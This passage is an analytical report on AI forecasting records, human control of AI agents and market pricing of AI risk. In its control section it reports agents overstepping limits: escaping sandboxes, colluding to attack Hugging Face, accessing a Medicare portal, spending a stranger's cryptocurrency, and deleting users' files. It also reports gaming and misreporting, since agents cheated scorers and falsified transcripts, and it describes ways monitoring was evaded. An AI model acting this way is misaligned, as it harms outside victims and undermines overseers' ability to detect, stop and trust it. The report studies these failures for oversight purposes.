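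The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. She reviewed her answers in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. Her forecast for the following year seems to have erred in the opposite direction. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March that already seemed too low to her.

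Some sceptics underestimated what models could learn. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. The following year, GPT-4 could answer questions about situations like this. LeCun's broader view, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, has no deadline and remains untested.

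But some forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story of how AI might progress from ordinary assistants to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It forecast that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

### Money and work

In a popular summary of the record, quoted by Epoch AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. If he is right, we would expect the people closest to AI to have overestimated its economic effects.

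Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion. The error was partly due to the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. The figure at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had started from there and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

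Cotra's forecast of about $17 billion was also too low. For December 2026 she predicted $110 billion for the three companies. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were already earning at a rate of $108 billion a year in the third quarter, so this forecast will probably be too low as well. *AI 2027* came closer. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company at the end of 2025, and the actual figure for OpenAI was about $20 billion.

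In his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted an AI revenue run rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026. The evaluation *How did Leopold do* (March 2026) found a run rate of at most $60 billion. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are combined, they passed $100 billion a few months late, but neither company has done so alone. Aschenbrenner also forecast a huge rise in investment in data centers and chips, and spending has exceeded that forecast.

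Revenue is also a poor measure of AI's effect on the economy. The $30.4 billion in revenue that surprised forecasters was about 0.1% of American GDP, so they could be off by a factor of two without any visible change in national productivity.

Forecasts about AI's effect on work have a weaker record. *AI 2027* assumed that AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. After METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, the forecasters decided that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. This account comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario. The forecast may still prove accurate for one company, Anthropic, where METR roughly estimates a twofold speed-up, though that estimate measures something slightly different.

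AI has made less progress on everyday tasks than on mathematics. In January 2026 Cotra listed ten things that AI might do by the end of the year, five she thought likely and five she thought unlikely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews those predictions as of August. Several AI systems had earned full marks at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, as she expected. Agents had also resolved more than a dozen open mathematical questions, which came close to a result she had thought unlikely. But she found no clear example of an agent organizing a child's birthday party for 20 guests from start to finish, and agents were still far from being able to organize a 100-guest wedding.

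Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Her results give some support to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who expects slower progress. In an October 2025 interview, he was asked about the bottlenecks for AI agents and replied, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). Organizing a birthday party requires an agent to deal with many people over several weeks without a serious mistake, even though it doesn't require brilliant reasoning.

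Forecasters who expected rapid progress also overestimated how strongly society would respond. The AI Digest respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The *AI 2027* forecasters say their biggest error was in predicting public attention. The survey question may miss much of the concern about AI, because a voter can worry about AI and still consider inflation more important. In November 2026, voters supported restrictions on data centers in nearly every local ballot on the subject.

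Aschenbrenner's political forecasts also fared badly. Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counts eight predictions about technology and infrastructure that had come true by May 2026 and eight about political economy that had proved false. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls his prediction that open-source models would fade his clearest miss, and estimates that Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. He argued more broadly that America should protect its lead by guarding model weights and algorithms, but there is much less to protect if that lead is only a few months.

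Patel's summary therefore needs two corrections. Broad panels of experts have underestimated benchmark results, but people who expected rapid AI progress predicted them fairly well. Those people overestimated public attention to AI and, at least at first, how much AI was speeding up research. They also underestimated revenue, the economic effect that is easiest to measure.

### When AGI will arrive

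The best-known forecasts of early AGI have not yet come due. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible", meaning models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. When *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which would mean by early 2030. Elon Musk has already missed an earlier date. He said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false.

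*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. Its forecasters later estimated how far behind schedule events were by dividing the actual pace of change by the predicted one for each measurable prediction, such as revenue or time horizon. Early in 2026, the average was about 65%. At that pace, the two steps would take about 32 and 51 months, which means late 2027 and the middle of 2029. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

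The estimated pace rose in August to between 70% and 90%. At a pace of 75%, coding would be automated in mid-2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The update defines this as the point when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, quoted in JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting*, explains that 2027 was the forecasters' "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians were somewhat later. Missing 2027 would not refute their forecast outright, because they never said that date was more likely than not. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely single year is 2027, but the forecaster gives a 75% chance to a later arrival, and the median is 2029. FutureSearch, which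 contributed to the scenario's timeline research, expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long to reach as the other forecasters expected.

Gary Marcus's forecast about AGI is harder to test. JLW Newsletter quotes him as highly doubting that AGI will arrive in three years but unable to "absolutely promise" that it won't in ten, so only a very early arrival would count against him. He made a riskier prediction when he said that by the end of 2025 no single system would complete more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. No developer demonstrated such a system that year, so he seems to have been right. He was also right in May 2026 to warn against treating Claude Mythos Preview as a break with the longer trend in capabilities. Karpathy's forecast that AGI is about a decade away can't be judged until the mid-2030s.

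AI researchers' forecasts have moved to earlier dates in successive surveys. The research group AI Impacts asks them when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in the latest survey. The organizers think employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find researchers.

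Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved the other way, toward later dates. In December 2024 they gave even odds of the first general AI system by 2031. By February 2026 their date was 2033, and by late July it had moved only slightly earlier, to October 2032. AI Impacts published its latest answers in September 2026 but collected them just before the Metaculus dates began to slip, so the two trends conflict less than they seem to. The *AI 2027* forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025 and then slightly earlier in 2026.

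| Who answered | When | What has to arrive | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | around the start of 2025 | machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts researchers | December 2024 | machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than nearly all professionals at non-physical work | 2047 |
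| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | the same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts researchers | December 2024 | machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 |

The two AI Impacts dates show how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet researchers put the two events 56 years apart. Quoting only 2042 or only 2098 can make the same researchers sound excited or dismissive.

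The Forecasting Research Institute sets a demanding standard for AGI. The AI has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. The institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, and including the other 20% moves the experts' date to about 2057. The institute also asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so experts have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

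Under a looser definition, AGI may already exist. In October 2026, 22.3% of 103 AI researchers told the news site Cybernews that it did, and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. The sample is small, but no plausible change in technology between May and October explains the gap between these answers and 2050.

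So far, forecasters' accuracy on recent benchmarks has not shown whose long-term predictions to trust. AI Digest respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views of long-term risks. Two forecasters can agree on every benchmark score for next year and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks benchmarks capture most of what matters and the other thinks they capture very little.

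### How forecasters come to look better or worse than they are

People remember forecasts that came true. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, owes much of his reputation to a 2021 blog post about what AI would look like by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right", then lists some exceptions, such as a predicted wave of AI propaganda that never came. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is a co-author of *AI 2027*. If a thousand people each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about one of them would get all ten right, and people would still be reading that person's forecast. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's judgment because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

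Loosely worded forecasts are easier to count as successes. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, without saying whose code. As a claim about all the world's software it was wrong, but it could have been true of a single team at Anthropic. A prediction by the economist Tyler Cowen is easier to check. He expected billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI within about two and a half years, or by about 2028. Sam Altman agreed and thought it could happen sooner.

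Sceptics' forecasts can also be vague. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic's reply to *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. If METR is right about Anthropic, an optimist could say this prediction is already false, and the critic could reply that people still direct the research.

Forecasters who grade themselves also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on "a major leaderboard". It counted the prediction as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 had come first in a web development ranking, though it acknowledged that the model did not lead overall.

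The 65% figure for *AI 2027* involved a similar choice. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters preferred the lower number. For the August update they dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change in what they counted. They also stated that their new dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date would not count against the forecast if a government had slowed development.

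Self-grading can also be too harsh. Suppose a forecaster believed that AI made researchers 1.3 times as fast and predicted that this would rise to 1.5 within a year. New evidence shows that the true starting figure was 1.1 and that it has since risen to 1.33. The actual gain of 0.23 is larger than the predicted 0.2, but measured from the mistaken starting point it is only 0.03, or 15% of the prediction. Something like this lowered *AI 2027*'s score for research speed, as one of its forecasters explained in a reply on Second Thoughts.

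Evaluations by outsiders also have weaknesses. JLW Newsletter mentions a tracker that rated *AI 2027* as 91% accurate after assessing only 18% of its predictions. The two evaluations that found Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast too high both relied heavily on Claude to gather and weigh the evidence.

Most prominent forecasters also benefit if people believe them. Amodei and Altman need investors to keep paying for computing, and a well-known sceptic would lose standing by changing sides. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund for AGI alongside his essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Yet his most successful forecast, the surge in AI investment, is one that such a fund could profit from.

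## Whether human control keeps pace

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realize this until a week after the attack ended. The incident is the best-documented evidence that AI is outrunning human control, but it may show only that one company ran a dangerous test badly. Deciding between these interpretations requires a way to measure control.

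### How to measure control

Human control of an AI system involves three separate abilities: keeping the system within its authorized scope, noticing when it goes beyond that scope, and stopping it. Whether control keeps pace depends on how often agents do things nobody authorized, how long people take to notice, and how long the agents continue once noticed. It also depends on whether tests still reveal what a model would do in real use.

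Suppose a company gives agents a million tasks a month. In one task out of 10,000, the agent goes beyond its assigned scope and continues for ten days before anyone stops it. The company has 100 such cases a month, with about 33 in progress at any time. If it gives agents ten times as many tasks, it has to make these cases ten times rarer or ten times shorter to keep the number in progress at 33. Control can therefore fall behind even while each agent becomes more reliable. More capable agents can also do more damage in a day, so the cases would have to become rarer or shorter still to keep the total damage from growing.

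### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given weakness in software and retrieve a secret string of data as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model it never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

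METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. If there were at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% took part, but those that did worked together, and one agent gave others hundreds of assignments.

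The agents obtained administrator access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Nobody had asked the agents to do this. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the secret strings but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to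 break things".

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. No model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Impossible tasks also occur in ordinary work. In May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files it could not open, and it tried to get around the block on internet access.

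Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. In one case, an agent copied a hidden reference answer instead of recreating the program and received a positive reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Yoshua Bengio thinks the agents learned to cheat this way, because a scoring program that fails to detect cheating still rewards it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

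### From the first warning to the shutdown

OpenAI's timeline shows that people saw parts of the problem long before they understood it:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue. |
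| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over a shared internal service, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests on a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
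| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

The alert that led to the shutdown came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July. But staff had received a relevant alert on 27 June, 22 days before the shutdown, and decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July, the managers responsible for incidents did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

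Stopping the agents also took time. On 19 July, the first shutdowns came about five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time agents read 956 stored passwords and keys. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

Two other cases went unnoticed for far longer than the 11 days in the Hugging Face case. In June an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, but this was discovered only in August. On 26 June a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a task, and OpenAI discovered this in September. These cases may have taken longer to discover partly because neither caused an outage or prompted a victim to go public.

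After July, OpenAI set itself a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff who cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. California alleges in a lawsuit that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during training, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing problems, and the main delay was now in the human response, which matters because an agent that works several times as fast as a person can do a lot in two hours.

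Monitoring in OpenAI's commercial products has a similar weakness. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so it may stop a conversation only after a harmful step. OpenAI warns customers that the system can also miss problems and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

### Whether tests still reveal what a model would do

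OpenAI's main remedy is to have other AI models read the agents' chains of thought. It says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI is judging its own system after learning what to look for.

The method works only while a model's written reasoning is readable and reflects what it does. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The exercise was meant to find weaknesses, and its result doesn't mean that models were already exploiting them.

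Records of what agents do may become less trustworthy. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small, easily spotted experiments, and METR found no successful attempt to delete evidence afterwards. Still, investigators had to consider for the first time whether the agents they were investigating had edited the evidence.

METR's investigation also shows how hard such inquiries have become. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used AI agents to read most of the material, with about $400,000 worth of free computing, and warned that the agents made mistakes. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had shut off access to it.

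They also could not investigate whether agents would do worse things under other conditions or whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, the questions that matter most for predicting future behaviour. METR had earlier called for inquiries into both, according to The Decoder, but the agreement with OpenAI left them out.

The UK AI Security Institute has published some of the few independent test results that state the total number of runs. In one set of 122 runs, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs (8%). If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. These figures apply to those agents in that test, and ordinary customers may see a much lower rate.

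The institute also tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is unusually direct evidence that a more capable model can be harder to keep within its scope. But the measure counts only completed attacks, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than more attempts. The simulation is also weak evidence of how often Astra would do this with its safeguards on.

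Companies still produce most safety ratings themselves. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. It also reported that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. That experiment was preliminary, and no outsider has confirmed the result. Anthropic also writes its own risk reports, although METR reviewed two sections of its August report in October.

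### Whether incidents are becoming more common

Published counts of incidents rose quickly in 2026, but they measure different things. By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that the company had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized agent activity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 cases public. These counts cannot be read as a trend, because a single incident can involve 700 agents or affect several organizations.

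A count can also rise without any new incidents. The four cases that OpenAI added to its page in mid-October had all happened in June. OpenAI often needed two or three months to discover an incident, so in October it would not yet have known about many from August and September. The fact that most of the 19 cases dated from May or June therefore doesn't show that its new safeguards worked.

How much companies disclose matters as much. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have looked harder or published more, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave more often. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

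On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework under which it would disclose incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. It had previously treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, mainly as a research topic for technical publications, according to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Four outside researchers had revealed that incident, in which OpenAI's agents were posting on a disused wiki, Gizmodo reports. A rise in the incident count after 16 September is partly a result of the new policy.

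Researchers need the number of runs as well as the number of incidents to tell whether agents are acting outside their scope more often. If a company has 5 incidents in a million runs one year and 20 in 10 million the next, the number of incidents has quadrupled but the rate has fallen by 60%. No company publishes enough data to calculate this rate across all its agents.

OpenAI's review of the training behind the Hugging Face incident found that cheating became more common as training went on, and that in one run agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but the rate of the more serious kind rose sharply. OpenAI chose to examine this training because it had gone wrong, so these increases may not be typical. Together with the UK institute's comparison of Astra and Sol, they suggest that stronger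 training can make such behavior worse, but they do not establish that rates are rising across the industry.

### The case that people are still in control

Many of the incidents came from badly designed tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Meta and Google have also had incidents in tests. When people connect a hacking test to the real internet by mistake, an agent may attack a real company while trying to follow its instructions, and the remedy is to configure the test correctly.

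This explanation is less convincing for Hugging Face, because METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their task. It also doesn't cover failures in ordinary use. In July the OECD's incident monitor recorded in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. An AI system wrote that summary from press reports, and the summary doesn't show how common the problem was.

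Even with better safeguards, a product can have more failures than a test because it is used much more. If an agent acts outside its scope in 1% of 20,000 test runs, that is 200 cases. If it does so in only 0.01% of 10 million product runs, that is 1,000 cases, though most of these would probably be minor.

OpenAI has also shown that it can pause its own work. It paused part of Astra's training for two weeks in the summer and kept a larger training run on hold, and Sam Altman said it was "a good time to slow down", as quoted by the blogger Zvi. After the September incident, the company paused other work with its most capable models, then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Earlier, OpenAI had noticed problems during a limited internal deployment, paused access, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under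 monitoring, according to a July post that Zvi also quotes.

These cases are strong evidence that companies can still intervene. They are weaker evidence that companies will intervene early enough, since the largest pauses followed incidents. A pause also becomes more expensive as more customers and investors depend on the next model.

AI may also help people keep up. Anthropic's automated researchers, agents that do AI research, mitigated ten target failures. If such work becomes cheap, supervision could grow along with capability. But someone has to identify a failure before it can become a target, and several of OpenAI's incidents went unnoticed for months.

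Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that most control over AI lies outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters, browsers and staff training are better defenses against fraud. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is how much it can change in the world, and say that people decide how much power to grant it. Engineers already limit machines they don't fully trust, for instance by giving each program only the permissions it needs or by automatically halting trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast.

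The Hugging Face incident supports much of this. Hugging Face ended the attack with ordinary security work, without having access to the model or knowing who had built it. OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping the test after the first alert. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reaches a similar conclusion from a much more hostile position. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety, and dismissed talk of "rogue AI systems run amok" as science fiction.

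However, the agents got out of OpenAI's isolated environment by defeating controls outside the model, using previously unknown flaws in the surrounding software. When OpenAI fixed the first flaws and resumed testing, the agents found another way out within about a day. External controls therefore have to improve as models get better at finding such flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders, who can examine and repair their own systems first, and OpenAI now plans to use its models this way. The argument depends on defenders making those repairs before they give a more capable agent access, which OpenAI did not do in July.

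### What companies and governments have changed

OpenAI cut research models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all such work. In November it began a pilot programme that gives four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce) access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

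The pilot resembles a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Industry coordination and international cooperation are harder, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Anthropic had acknowledged this in February, when it dropped from its safety framework a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

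On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that American legislators are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

European rules set firmer deadlines but leave gaps. The European Union's code of practice gives a developer five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents posting on a disused wiki fit neither category clearly. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of an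 incident, so the rules don't shorten the months that one may go undiscovered. The reports go to regulators, not the public.

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California asked a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and accused the company of obstructing the state's investigation. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the suit singled it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. If the case forces OpenAI to produce records of the more than 80 incidents, outsiders could learn how long each one lasted and who noticed it.

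## Whether markets price the risk of losing control

Share prices can reflect only part of the risk of losing control. A lawsuit such as California's can cost OpenAI money, so its investors have a reason to care whether its agents stay within their scope. They have less reason to care about damage that someone else will pay for. A disaster that nobody survives would wipe out every investment, so it gives them no reason to prefer one over another.

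### What reaches shareholders

A control failure lowers a company's value if it reduces the profit shareholders expect. Customers may leave, regulators may ban a product, or engineers may have to delay a release. Raising money can also become harder. Investing News Network (2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out listing its shares in 2026, and that Sam Altman called the timing ill-advised "given everything happening with safety".

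Harm to outsiders affects a developer's share price only if the developer has to pay for it. Suppose an AI agent destroys records worth $50 million to a hospital that has no contract with the developer. If the hospital can't win in court, the developer loses nothing directly. If the hospital has a 40% chance of recovering the full amount, investors should expect a loss of $20 million.

Even under strict liability, shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 billion. The remaining $90 billion or more falls on people whose losses the share price doesn't reflect.

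### Why extinction disappears from relative prices

Suppose a bond will pay $100 in ten years, and a share will pay either $200 or $50 on the same date, with equal probability. Ignoring discounting and risk aversion, the share is worth $125, or 1.25 times as much as the bond. If investors come to believe there is a 20% chance of human extinction before that date, the share is worth $100 and the bond $80, so the ratio is still 1.25.

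Andrews and Farboodi prove more generally that the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect in scenarios where money still has value. Similarly, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic's stock and bonds "perform identically" if AI kills everyone.

Extinction risk would affect assets differently depending on when they pay out. A risk of 1% a year would noticeably lower the price of a share, because most of its value comes from distant profits, but would hardly change the price of a bond due next month. An ordinary rise in interest rates would have the same effect, so investors could not tell from the fall alone what had caused it.

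Markets can more easily price a disaster that people survive. If AI agents crippled the banking system for a year, government bonds might still pay while many companies failed. Fear of such an event should make safe bonds more valuable relative to shares.

### The fall of 14 September

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on Saturday, 12 September 2026, and AI shares fell around the world on Monday. The table's closing figures come from 정's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), and SoftBank's fall comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

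| Shares | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta (cybersecurity) | +12% to +14% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −5.9% |
| Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials (chips and equipment) | −7.1% to −9.7% |
| SoftBank | −11% |

South Korea's main index was down 3.6%, and the memory chip maker SK Hynix was down more than 5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown*.

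There was other bad news that day. The Business Times' *US stocks* reports that the ten-year Treasury yield briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, that traders saw a 90% chance of an interest rate rise that week, and that oil rose after strikes on Saudi energy infrastructure. But higher interest rates and oil prices hurt most companies, and the S&P 500 fell only 0.5%. Business software companies such as ServiceNow and Adobe rallied. So the calls for a slowdown probably caused most of the 5.4-percentage-point gap between chip makers and the wider market.

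SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret, because Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI that weekend. Investors may have been reacting to the longer wait before SoftBank could sell its stake, as well as to the risk of slower development.

The size of the fall doesn't show how likely investors thought a slowdown was, because a near-certain short delay and an unlikely catastrophe for chip makers could lower prices by the same amount. At a required return of 10%, postponing all of a company's profits by seven and a half months would lower its value by about 5.9%. A rise of 12 percentage points in the chance of an event that halves its value would lower it by about as much.

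Analysts mostly expected a small effect. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that there would be no "material slowdown", and other analysts pointed out that companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS also doubted that development would slow sharply, because leading AI companies had only recently started large new infrastructure projects. But he called the debate a considerable new risk for chip makers, because investors were already counting on a very favourable outcome for construction.

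Chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network, as Meta's new AI assistant, Muse, became a hit. Investors may also have concluded that no slowdown was coming. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Donald Trump had dismissed the risks and that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. If that was the reason, the recovery reflects a lower chance of a pause and is little evidence of whether AI had become easier to control. A failed attempt to slow AI development could restore chip makers' expected profits while increasing the risk to everyone else.

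### Incidents without a clear reaction

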